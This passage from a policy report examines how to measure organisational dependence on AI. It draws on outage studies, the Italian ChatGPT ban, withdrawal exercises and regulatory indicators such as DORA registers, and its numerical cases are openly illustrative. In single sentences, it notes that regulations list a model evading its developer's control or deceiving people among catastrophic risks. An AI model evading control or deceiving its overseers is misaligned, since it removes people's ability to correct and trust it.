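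Neither study observed a complete withdrawal of AI. Italians' searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool. Output fell by 5.2% in projects that used only programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects that used only other languages. Bonabi and colleagues treat these falls as similar and conclude that few developers switched to Copilot. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect a smaller fall in the languages Copilot fully supported if some developers had switched.

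This is early evidence about a weak tool. ChatGPT was then four months old and could not do long programming tasks by itself. One test that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite found errors in 52% of its answers to programming questions. Developers had hardly had time to lose skills or make promises they could keep only with its help.

### Newer evidence from outages

More recent outages have interrupted users of much stronger systems. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public ledger of financial transactions. The ledger shows when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade. Wu compared these records with a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers.

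The table shows the estimated effect of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on the number of accounts releasing a new trading program.

| Day | Releases compared with normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

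The shortfalls on the first three days add up to 0.85 of a normal day's releases. The rise on the last day offsets about a quarter of that, though the rise could be chance. The other missing releases may have come later or not at all.

Programs that were already running kept trading at their usual rate. They have to act within milliseconds, so they cannot wait for a language model. These developers seem to need AI to build their programs quickly but not to run them, and a measure that combined the two activities would have hidden this difference.

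The same accounts released other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, so a general slowdown does not explain the fall. But forced sales of borrowers' collateral also became much rarer during outages, and Wu could not establish why. Outages may also tend to happen on days that differ in other ways. The effect on new programs was smaller on Base, a related network, and did not appear in some measures. The study is a single-author preprint. The ledger does not show who uses AI or who switched supplier during an outage.

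Outages have smaller effects on investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that private investors trade 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also uses outages to show that many investors let ChatGPT influence their decisions. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that during the Italian ban, financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. These results are good evidence of reliance, but they would be evidence of dependence only if the missing trades and forecasts caused serious harm.

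Some benefits of AI can persist during an outage. Wu cites a study in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, presumably because they had learned from it.

Output figures can also miss a fall in quality. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent LLM users in South Korea worked without LLMs for four days and kept a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or abandoned them, and some accepted lower standards. One graduate student stopped perfecting her English in messages to her professor. Another participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week. But some found that other people helped them more than an LLM did, and participants reported understanding their work better. A study of ten volunteers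 cannot show how common these reactions are, but the diaries suggest that an assessor should record postponed tasks and check the quality of finished ones.

### What counts of outages leave out

Ookla, a company that tracks internet performance, analysed 471 days of reports to Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working. It found 51 major disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot between January and March 2026, compared with six in the same months of 2025. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), a service has a major disruption day when it receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Two services disrupted on the same date count as two days.

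Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, but the way Ookla sets the threshold probably inflates that number. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 40% of the way through the period. Those early months lower its median to the level of a quiet day since then, so its threshold was easier to cross once it had many more users. The other three services had 12 disruption days between them, compared with at most six a year earlier. ChatGPT had only two, and it received fewer reports on a typical day in April 2026 than in April 2025.

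Ookla counts complaints, which don't show how much work was lost. Ten thousand people might report a failed chatbot but lose little work because they can write their own emails. If an AI agent that schedules a factory's maintenance stops overnight, the failure might go unreported. To measure how much work an outage disrupted, an assessor needs the affected organisations' records of late, abandoned and faulty work. She can use Ookla's figures to choose which dates to examine.

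### When the second supplier fails too

A contract with a second AI supplier helps only if that supplier is working when the first is not. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*. A firm that had arranged to switch from one of them to another might have found both unavailable.

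Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime coincides with the other's, both will be down together for nearly nine hours. A firm that multiplied the two failure rates would then underestimate its time without either supplier tenfold.

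ITPro does not give a cause for the September disruptions, but suppliers can easily fail together if they use the same cloud company. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) quotes an Ookla analyst who considers AI a deeper single point of failure than cloud computing alone, because an AI service can fail on its own as well as when its cloud provider fails. When AI companies gave a cause for the disruptions in Wu's registry, they cited a cloud provider in 27% of cases and too much demand in 19%. These shares may not be typical, since 95% of status reports give no cause. Demand could also spread a failure if one supplier's customers all move to another at once and overload it.

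Even if the second supplier is running, switching to it may be difficult. An analyst told ITPro that a firm cannot simply transfer logins or a conversation in progress to another model. The firm can keep its own copies of prompts and outputs, but it still has to check that the new model does the work properly. A firm that cannot tolerate several hours without AI therefore also needs a manual process or a reduced service that requires no AI.

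### Withdrawals by decision

An outage usually ends within hours, but the deliberate withdrawal of a system can last for months or be permanent. Cases from 2026 include the suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its launch, OpenAI's plan to stop supplying its models to the programming tool Cursor, and the US Defense Department's phase-out of Claude. Each case involves one model or supplier while others remain available, so measuring the effects would show how easily users could replace that model or supplier, not whether they could work without AI.

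Advance notice also changes what an assessor needs to measure. A firm given six months to leave a supplier might see no fall in output on the last day, but still have spent thousands of hours rewriting prompts, repeating safety checks and retraining staff. The assessor would need records of those hours, of any work the firm gave up, and of the quality of its work before and after the move. The announcement of a withdrawal contains none of this information, so it is not evidence of dependence by itself.

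### Running a withdrawal exercise

An organisation can also temporarily switch off its own access to AI to measure the effect. It first has to decide which systems to stop. If it stops the agents that write code but not those that monitor it, it won't learn whether people could take over the monitoring. It should also record how much work it has to deliver and let similar teams keep using AI, so that it can distinguish the effect of the withdrawal from that of a quiet month.

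The organisation should use technical controls to block access to AI instead of relying on promises, since people in experiments often use AI when told not to. It should start with work where delays do little harm, and agree in advance on the conditions for ending the exercise early. If a team needs AI for an urgent job, the manager can allow it and record the exception, because the number of exceptions is a useful measure of dependence.

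Suppose a software firm runs an eight-week exercise with one maintenance team. Before AI, the team completed 70 repairs a week. It now completes 100 a week with AI, and the firm has promised its customers 80.

| Week | AI available | Repairs completed | Promised repairs overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | All | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | Second supplier only | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | None | 50 | 30 |
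| 5 | None | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | None | 66 | 64 |
| 7 | None | 70 | 74 |
| 8 | All | 115 | 39 |

In week 3 the team loses its main supplier but keeps most of its output. The firm can express how well the second supplier works as a substitute by comparing the first week with it to the first week without any AI:

share of the loss avoided = (90 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 80%

This may be too optimistic, because in a real outage other firms would be switching to the same supplier.

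In week 4 the team completes 50 repairs, 30 fewer than it committed to. It used to complete 70, so 20 of the missing repairs are due to lost ability and the other 10 to raised need. By week 7 the team is back to 70, so the lost ability was temporary. The raised need remains, and further practice is unlikely to meet it.

The overdue repairs show whether the shortfall matters. There are 74 in week 7, and 39 remain even after a week of extra work with AI. If the delayed work is small improvements to a website, the firm has learned that it can manage without AI, but if it is fixing faults in hospital software, the firm depends on AI and should have ended the exercise early. The firm should also have someone inspect a sample of repairs from each week, in case the team completed more of them by doing worse work.

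The firm can then set a recovery time objective, a target for how quickly it must restore a service after a failure. If customers can wait two weeks for a repair, a fallback that takes a month to organise is too slow. An exit plan that a regulator requires needs the same kind of rehearsal, because staff may find that a written step does not work.

### Why short tests mislead

If the firm had ended the test after one week without AI, it would have seen the team complete 50 repairs and overestimated the team's loss of skill. A test of a day or two could underestimate the loss, because people can put off difficult tasks until the AI returns. The shorter, better-paid experiments that METR is considering would not remove this problem.

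Output can also recover and then fall again. Bonabi and colleagues estimated that in the first week of the Italian ban, developers' output was 8% below its level in the week before the ban. In the next three weeks, it was 3%, 1% and 7% below that level. The weekly estimates are imprecise, so the second fall may be chance, but anyone who stopped measuring after three weeks would have missed it and concluded that the developers had adapted.

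A short withdrawal can also miss rare faults. If faults that require deep knowledge of the system occur at random about once every six months, a four-week withdrawal has only a 14% chance of including one, so the team could pass the exercise without facing the problem it is least able to solve. To avoid this, the firm can plant such a fault in a copy of its system and ask the team to find it.

A single exercise, even a long one, will miss losses that build up while people are using AI, as experienced staff leave, beginners learn less, and more code goes unread. To detect these losses, the firm has to repeat the exercise, perhaps every year, and compare how much work people complete without AI. If the team completes 50 repairs in its first week without AI this year, 45 next year and 40 the year after, its ability to work without AI is declining.

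The percentage fall in output would be misleading here. If better AI raises the team's normal output from 100 repairs to 130 while its unaided output stays at 50, the fall grows from 50% to 62% even though nobody has lost any skill. The team has become more dependent on AI only to the extent that the firm has promised the extra 30 repairs to customers.

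## Indicators that regulators use or have proposed

Regulators' closest indicators of dependence on AI come from finance, where supervisors worry that one technology company's failure could stop many banks on the same day. These supervisors have developed measures of how much banks depend on outside suppliers, and a laboratory or engineering firm could adopt several of them with little change. But the measures would not reveal whether a bank could work without AI, which it may be unable to do even if it can easily replace its AI supplier. Regulators do not make laboratories test this by switching off their AI for a month.

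### What financial supervisors count

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators that supervisors could collect. The board coordinates financial authorities across countries, but its advice does not bind them. The table groups the report's main indicators of dependence on outside AI suppliers and adds a weakness of each group.

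| What supervisors want to know | Indicators | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside | Share of AI applications that outside suppliers provide; share built on pre-trained models | Some firms count a bought model as their own once they have modified it |
| How much a failure would matter | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in recovery plans | Firms mostly judge for themselves what is critical |
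| How concentrated supply is | Number of critical services that rest on one supplier or on closely connected ones; market shares | Separate suppliers may use the same cloud company |
| How easily firms could switch | Cost and time of switching; number of competitors; relative price and performance of AI services | A rival model can score as well and still take months to install |
| How far the harm would spread | Number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations, and the share of the sector's assets held by such users | Neither figure shows how long an interruption would last |

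The board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal duties. This is close to the definition of dependence given at the start.

Supervisors have made less progress with the harder questions. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many ask firms about their outside AI suppliers, but only a few ask which services are critical, and the board found little evidence that any examine in depth how easily a service could be replaced. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none do so more often, so a firm could adopt AI and build a critical service around it before the next round of data collection.

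British surveys that the board cites show why several indicators are better than one. Outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses in UK financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers received 44% of firms' mentions of model suppliers, up from 18%. However, firms rated only about 16% of the externally supplied uses as highly material, and the share of mentions does not measure how much important work a supplier does.

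The board suggests proxies such as AI patents, job advertisements and technology spending where direct data are missing. These are easy to collect but mostly measure adoption, so they are even weaker evidence of dependence than the share of research that AI does.

### Registers and exit plans in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made some of this measurement compulsory since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for outside technology services and to tell their supervisor in good time about any planned contract that supports a critical or important function.

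For those functions, a firm needs an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking rules or giving clients a worse service. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must show how the firm would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. This helps with a planned departure but not with a sudden failure. The act separately requires contingency measures for sudden failures.

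The official template for the register, also on EUR-Lex, turns these duties into data. For each function, the firm enters a recovery time objective in hours. For each outside service that supports a critical function, it answers questions such as these:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How easily could another supplier replace this one? | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily substitutable |
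| Does the firm have an exit plan? | Yes; no |
| How hard would it be to bring the service in-house? | Easy; difficult; highly complex |
| What would be the impact of discontinuing the service? | Low; medium; high; not assessed |
| Has the firm identified another supplier? | Yes; no; not assessed |

An engineering firm could complete the same form for its AI tools in a few days, and would probably learn something from the questions it couldn't answer. But the answers are the firm's own judgments, and it would enter the same "yes" whether it had rehearsed its exit or only written a plan. An assessor should ask for the date and results of the last rehearsal.

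EU supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial sector and need direct oversight. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the numerical tests. A supplier must support critical functions at 10% or more of the firms in at least one category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. It must also serve institutions that matter to the wider financial system. At least 10% of the firms in some category must either have no alternative supplier with the required capacity or find it highly difficult to switch. Suppliers that pass all these tests go through a qualitative assessment.

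Asking each firm whether an alternative supplier has enough capacity is useful, but it can miss a shortage across firms. Suppose 100 firms use the same AI supplier, and its only rival has room for 20 more customers. Each firm can truthfully report that an alternative with enough capacity exists, so the reported share of firms without one is zero. If the supplier fails, the rival will have no room for 80 of them. To detect this shortage, a supervisor would have to compare the rival's spare capacity with the combined needs of all 100 firms.

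### How a shared cloud provider hides concentration

Suppose 100 engineering firms each have one critical AI service, and every firm has arranged a backup with a second AI supplier.

| AI supplier | Firms it serves | Their backup supplier | Cloud provider it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | C | X |
| B | 25 | A | Y |
| C | 20 | D | X |
| D | 15 | B | X |
| E | 10 | A | Z |

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. For the AI suppliers it is:

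0.30<sup>2</sup> + 0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.20<sup>2</sup> + 0.15<sup>2</sup> + 0.10<sup>2</sup> = 0.225

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same concentration, here about 4.4. The market looks fairly diverse. If any one AI supplier fails, all its customers can move to their backups, provided those have enough spare capacity.

But suppliers A, C and D all run on cloud provider X, so 65 of the 100 services depend on it. The index for cloud providers is:

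0.65<sup>2</sup> + 0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.10<sup>2</sup> = 0.495

This is equivalent to having only two equally large providers. If X fails, A's 30 customers cannot switch to C, and C's 20 customers cannot switch to D, because their backups are down too. Only D's 15 customers can switch to their backup, B. So half the firms lose their critical service, although each could say it had a second supplier.

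The DORA register can expose part of this problem. It ranks direct suppliers as 1, their subcontractors as 2, and so on down the chain. For critical functions, firms must list every subcontractor whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. A supervisor who sorted the 100 registers by subcontractor would find X in 65 of them.

The clouds that backup suppliers use are harder to trace. A firm has to report whether it has identified an alternative supplier, but naming it is optional, and the firm may not know which cloud the alternative uses. The supervisor could work this out from the registers of firms that already use the alternative. A research institute that checks only its own contracts would have to ask its backup supplier. It should also ask whether the supplier could move to another cloud at full load, since some AI companies use several.

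### Britain's oversight of critical suppliers

Britain also lets its financial regulators supervise important suppliers directly. HM Treasury (2024) traces this regime to a 2021 warning from a Bank of England committee about growing reliance on a small number of cloud and other providers. Parliament passed the legal framework in 2023. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, five years after the warning, and cover subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

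The Treasury chose the four for their cloud and technology services, and none is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury can still add others.

Regulators can require designated companies to test how they would cope with severe scenarios, report incidents, assess themselves and submit to expert reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. These duties should produce better information than a customer could obtain alone. But HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) says that oversight covers only systemic services to the financial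 sector, and that financial firms remain responsible for managing risks from their suppliers. A university using the same cloud might benefit from its greater reliability but would have no right to the test results.

Supervising a supplier makes it less likely to fail, but doesn't make its customers better able to cope if it does. It could even make them less able to cope, because banks with a very reliable supplier may stop practising how they would leave it, just as Bainbridge's operators got little practice on reliable plants.

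### Rules on what people must be able to do

Rules on human competence bear more directly on whether people can manage without AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

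The act sets no test or pass mark for any of this, so an organisation could show that it had trained its overseers without showing that they catch errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective, which may explain why the law is vague. They distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. An overseer who is good at detecting errors may still be unable to take over, because recognising a wrong answer can be much easier than producing the right one. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

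Article 14 requires that the operator be able to stop the system, but it does not limit the harm that stopping it would cause (*W* in the earlier inequality). The rule also would not cover most research and engineering. The act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, and research is not on its list of high-risk uses. An AI system that controls a safety component of an electricity grid would count as high-risk, but one that helps the grid company's engineers write software generally would not.

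American rules for nuclear reactor operators are much more specific. To get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators must pass a written examination and an operating test, which at power reactors includes a simulator. They must then pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which can last up to two years. To keep their licences active, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must work at least 40 hours under supervision before resuming their normal duties.

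These rules are binding, unlike the advice on manual flying, and they measure practice, knowledge and performance separately. Operators must practise for at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter, slightly more than the four hours a week engineers spent tracing faults in the earlier example. The tests use the plant's normal controls, so they do not show how operators would manage without automation, but examiners can simulate equipment failures for operators to handle.

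A similar licence could work for engineers who maintain a grid's control software, because the system is known and examiners can plant faults in a copy of it. It would suit scientists less well. Examiners can agree on the right response to a loss of reactor coolant, but not on the right next experiment in a new field, and a simulator cannot contain results that nobody has discovered.

### What developers of advanced AI have to report

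The companies where AI research automation has gone furthest now face some reporting duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and commits signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on each one. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

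Of these rules, this comes closest to a duty to report AI research automation. The code also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. But a description of use need not include the share of research that AI does, or what would happen if the AI stopped doing it. The duties also mainly cover models that companies put on the market, so a company that doesn't release its best research model may have little to report.

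California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The amended act uses most of California's text, including its coverage of internal use, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident.

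| Rule | What developers report about internal use | Does it measure dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | How they use a model, including to develop other models | No |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No |

The American laws are unlikely to reveal dependence even indirectly. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as a model evading its developer's control. A company whose researchers gradually forgot how to work without AI would have nothing to report under this definition until a particular incident seemed likely. The EU code lists people losing the ability to shut down a model among its risks, but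 it concentrates on causes such as deception by the model. A company could add to its risk assessment how disruptive it would be to stop using AI, and a regulator could reasonably ask for this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a section on risks to human autonomy. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, but notes that little is known about long-term effects. Its evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy study described earlier. The report advises governments on the science but does not recommend particular policies or require anyone to measure these effects.

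### Dependence on a supplier and dependence on AI

Financial supervisors ask what happens if a supplier fails, which is reasonable because suppliers fail far more often than AI as a whole becomes unusable. But their measures can mislead anyone who uses them to judge dependence on AI itself. Suppose two laboratories complete the DORA template for the AI systems that plan their experiments. The first uses one specialised supplier, but its staff practise a manual method every month. The second can choose among five suppliers and also keeps an open-weight model that it can run on its own computers. The template could make the second laboratory look less dependent, even though nobody there can plan an experiment without AI.

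| Question | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Could another supplier replace this one? | Not substitutable | Easily substitutable |
| Has it identified another supplier? | No | Yes |
| Could it bring the service in-house? | Highly complex | Easy |
| What is the impact of losing this service? | Low | Low |
| How long would it take to restore the work with no AI at all? (not in the template) | Two days | Unknown |

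The first laboratory looks worse on the first three questions but is much better off on the last, which the template does not ask. The two laboratories give the same answer about impact for different reasons, since one would fall back on people and the other on another AI system.

The in-house question is especially easy to misread. When a bank brings an ordinary service in-house, its own staff usually take over the work, but an "in-house" AI model may just run on the bank's own computers. The Financial Stability Board points out that open-weight models can reduce dependence on particular suppliers. However, they don't help a firm that has to stop using AI because all the available models share a fault.

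The same difference appears among the 100 engineering firms. None of them stop if one AI supplier fails, but 50 stop if cloud provider X fails. If 70 of the firms no longer have anyone who can do the work without AI, a fault affecting every model would stop all 70. Regulators could not have estimated that number from the concentration index or the list of backup suppliers.

Supervisors could close much of this gap by adding a few questions to the register. Firms would state how much of each critical function people could perform without AI, how soon they could start, how long they could continue, and when the firm last tested this. Some authorities told the board that they prefer rules that treat all technologies alike. To satisfy them, the questions could ask about the loss of any automated system. The extra work would be modest if the questions applied only to critical functions, as DORA's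 exit plans do. Few laboratories would need to answer them about drafting papers, but a laboratory that tests drinking water probably should answer them about its analyses.

No regulator appears to have proposed an indicator of dependence on AI for scientific or engineering research. The nearest proposals, the automation metrics of Chan and colleagues and the comprehension audits of Bodkin and colleagues, come from researchers, and no law requires companies to adopt either. Research also has no supervisor that collects registers from every institution, as banking does. Public funders may be best placed to start, since they already ask laboratories for data management plans and could also ask them how they would continue a project without AI.

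## Judging a case from several indicators

A laboratory that took every measurement described so far would have a percentage of work done by AI, some test scores, a few audit grades, a record of one bad month without AI and a list of suppliers. It can't average them, because a good result on one measure may not make up for a bad result on another. Having five suppliers doesn't help a laboratory that has to stop using all of them, and excellent staff are not enough if the laboratory has promised more than they can do.

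The definition of dependence suggests a better way to combine the readings. For each function, meaning each kind of work that other people rely on, an assessor needs two lengths of time. The first is how long users could manage with what people can supply without AI before the shortfall did serious harm. The second is how long the organisation would need to make up the shortfall another way. If the second is longer than the first, the organisation depends on AI for that function.

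The shortfall is the difference between commitments and unaided performance. Comprehension and past recoveries show how quickly staff could reduce it, and substitutability shows whether anyone else could. The share of the work that AI does is not part of the comparison, but it helps the assessor decide which functions to examine first.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes a similar procedure for financial firms. A firm lists the AI systems behind each important service and sorts them into three classes. A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the firm could switch in time to something worse, such as a manual process or fixed rules. It is irreducible if the firm has no viable fallback. The firm then concentrates on irreducible systems in critical services.

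Shelby's examples are invented, but they show why each service needs its own judgement. A bank's AI assistant for customer questions is degradable if the bank still has a contact centre with enough staff to take the calls. A model that monitors payments is irreducible if the bank has scrapped its earlier rule-based software, even though no customer sees the model. To judge dependence on AI as a whole, an assessor has to classify each system twice, once for the loss of its supplier and once for the loss of all AI.

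### Which readings move first, and who can obtain them

Chan and colleagues describe AI's scores on research tasks as a leading indicator of automation, while Bodkin and colleagues call the same scores a lagging proxy. Which label fits depends on what one wants to predict, since these scores do not show when a company's staff have stopped understanding the work. An indicator of dependence is leading if it changes while the organisation still has time to prepare for the AI being withdrawn.

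| Reading | When it moves | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work; hours of unaided practice | Before skills fade | The organisation; outsiders only if it reports them |
| Commitments beyond what people can supply | As soon as the organisation makes them | The organisation; each customer or funder for its own part |
| Comprehension | Before a fault that nobody can repair | Auditors with access to staff, code and records |
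| Unaided performance | After practice stops, but before a withdrawal | The organisation, or examiners it lets in |
| Substitutability | At any time, sometimes overnight | The organisation; supervisors, where many firms share a supplier |
| Recovery after a withdrawal | In good time if it is an exercise, too late if it is real | The organisation; customers see part of it |
| Late, abandoned or faulty work | Once the harm has begun | Customers, and the organisation if it keeps records |

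The readings that outsiders can obtain most easily are among the least useful. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers could estimate companies' headcount and computing use from public sources, and that governments could build confidential reporting systems for more sensitive figures, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Neither would show whether anyone could do the work without AI. Finding that out requires access to the organization. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside auditors, who could carry out comprehension audits if they had enough access. An ordinary research institute has no such auditors, so its funder or largest customer would have to ask for an audit.

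Repeated withdrawal exercises might give an even earlier sign. Park and colleagues note that many complex systems recover more slowly from disturbances, and fluctuate more, as they approach a sudden change. If a team took two weeks to regain its old pace in one year's exercise and five weeks in the next, its skills might be near such a change even though it regained the same level both times. Park and colleagues have not tested this on human skills, and the warning sign would apply only if skills collapse suddenly.

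### A research institute over four quarters

Suppose an institute analyses bacteria from hospital patients with severe infections, and doctors use the results to choose antibiotics. A result is useless after two days, so the institute can't clear a backlog later. Ten analysts do the work with an AI system, which interprets the bacteria's genomes and maintains the analysis software. Before AI, the same team could analyse at most 220 samples a week.

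The institute and the hospitals have agreed that missing more than 100 urgent results in one interruption would be serious harm. This threshold is illustrative, like all the numbers in the case. A real institute would have to set its own threshold with the doctors who use its results.

Each quarter, the analysts spend a week working without AI on stored samples, so that the exercise puts no patient at risk.

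| Reading | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the analysis that AI does | 30% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Urgent samples from hospitals each week | 200 | 215 | 245 | 280 |
| Samples staff can analyse each week without AI | 220 | 218 | 221 | 220 |
| Planted errors that staff catch without AI | 80% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| Parts of the current software that staff can explain, out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
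| Days to switch to a second AI supplier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weeks until extra trained analysts could start | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Results missed if all AI stopped | 0 | 0 | 288 | 720 |

The last row multiplies the weekly shortfall by the weeks until extra analysts could start. In the fourth quarter it is:

(280 − 220) × 12 = 720

At 60 missed results a week, the institute would pass its limit of 100 in less than two weeks, but it would need 12 weeks to find more analysts. It therefore depends on AI for this work.

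The whole shortfall comes from increased need. The analysts still work as fast and catch as many errors as they did before AI, so an assessor who tested only their skills would have found nothing wrong in any quarter. Another assessor might have noticed that AI's share had doubled and comprehension had fallen, diagnosed lost ability, and recommended more practice, which would have left the shortfall at 60.

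The fall in comprehension does not affect this result, because the institute keeps an older version of the software that its staff fully understand, and they used it in every exercise. But if the institute bought new sequencing machines whose data the old version could not read, the staff might be unable to analyse anything without AI, and comprehension would then be the most important reading in the table.

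Losing one supplier would do little harm. The institute would miss about 17 results in the two days before the second supplier took over.

The judgement for the fourth quarter is fairly secure. To stay within the limit, staff would have to analyse about 272 samples a week without AI, so the exercise would have to be wrong by more than 50 samples to reverse the judgement. In the third quarter an error of 16 would have been enough, and a one-week exercise could easily be wrong by that much.

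The best time to act was the second quarter, when the institute was not yet dependent. Demand had risen by 15 samples in one quarter and was only three samples below what staff could handle. Since new analysts take about a quarter to start, the institute had to start recruiting then.

Suppose instead that, in the fourth quarter, a nearby university laboratory had rehearsed analysing 60 samples a week without AI and could start within a week. The institute would then wait one week for extra analysts instead of 12, and it would miss 60 results, which is within its limit. It would not depend on AI for this work, even though every other measurement is the same.

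All this assumes that the institute knows when its AI has failed. Shelby warns that an AI system can keep returning results on time while they become less accurate. The institute could detect this by mixing in samples whose answers it already knows, and it could decide in advance what error rate would make it switch to manual work. Somebody also has to be able to order the switch. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human approval becomes a formality if the person giving it lacks the evidence, time or power to change what happens.

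### How the institute could misjudge its position

The institute's scientists also use AI to draft almost every paper and grant application. Writing is the institute's heaviest use of AI but not its greatest dependence on it, because the scientists can still write without AI and a paper that appears a month late does little harm.

The institute could also make the mistake of testing skills that no longer matter. Suppose it measured how quickly analysts can align genetic sequences by hand, a task that ordinary software took over long before AI. Falling scores would raise a false alarm about dependence on AI, and steady scores would be no reason for reassurance.

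Averaging across functions can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose the institute has five functions, and without AI its staff could deliver everything needed in four of them but only 79% of the hospital results. The average is 96%, which would pass an illustrative limit of 90%, even though the missing 21% of hospital results are all urgent ones for very ill patients. Each function therefore needs its own limit, just as a single critical gap is enough to fail a comprehension audit.

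Without a baseline from before AI, the institute could still find the shortfall, which depends only on what staff can do now and what hospitals need, but it would not know the cause. If the ten analysts had once handled 280 samples a week, the same shortfall of 60 would be due entirely to lost ability, and practice might be the cheapest remedy.

Staff may also learn to do well on the measurement. If the exercise always takes place in the last week of the quarter, analysts can practise the week before and managers can cancel leave. Announcing the exercise at short notice helps, and Bodkin and colleagues also recommend rotating auditors so that new people examine each team. Managers could cheat more easily by relabelling 60 samples a week as routine. This would remove the shortfall from the records, even though the patients were just as ill. The hospitals should therefore decide which samples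 are urgent.

Even an honest and careful assessor will sometimes raise false alarms and miss real cases. Suppose a funder sends a questionnaire about 100 functions at its institutes, ten of which are dependent on AI. If the questionnaire flags 80% of the dependent functions and 20% of the others, it flags 26 functions, and only eight of them are dependent.

The funder could act only on functions that a second test also flags. If that test is as accurate as the questionnaire and its errors are unrelated, about ten functions remain, of which six are dependent. But the funder then misses four of the ten dependent functions. In practice, the errors are often related because the same managers answer both, so the second test would remove fewer false alarms. The funder would do better to use the questionnaire to decide where to run withdrawal exercises, and to reserve expensive remedies for functions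 that fail them.

### Whether to fix the threshold in advance

The institute set its limit of 100 missed results before it saw the readings. Researchers disagree about whether fixed limits work, but they have mostly debated limits for the automation of AI research, not for dependence on AI.

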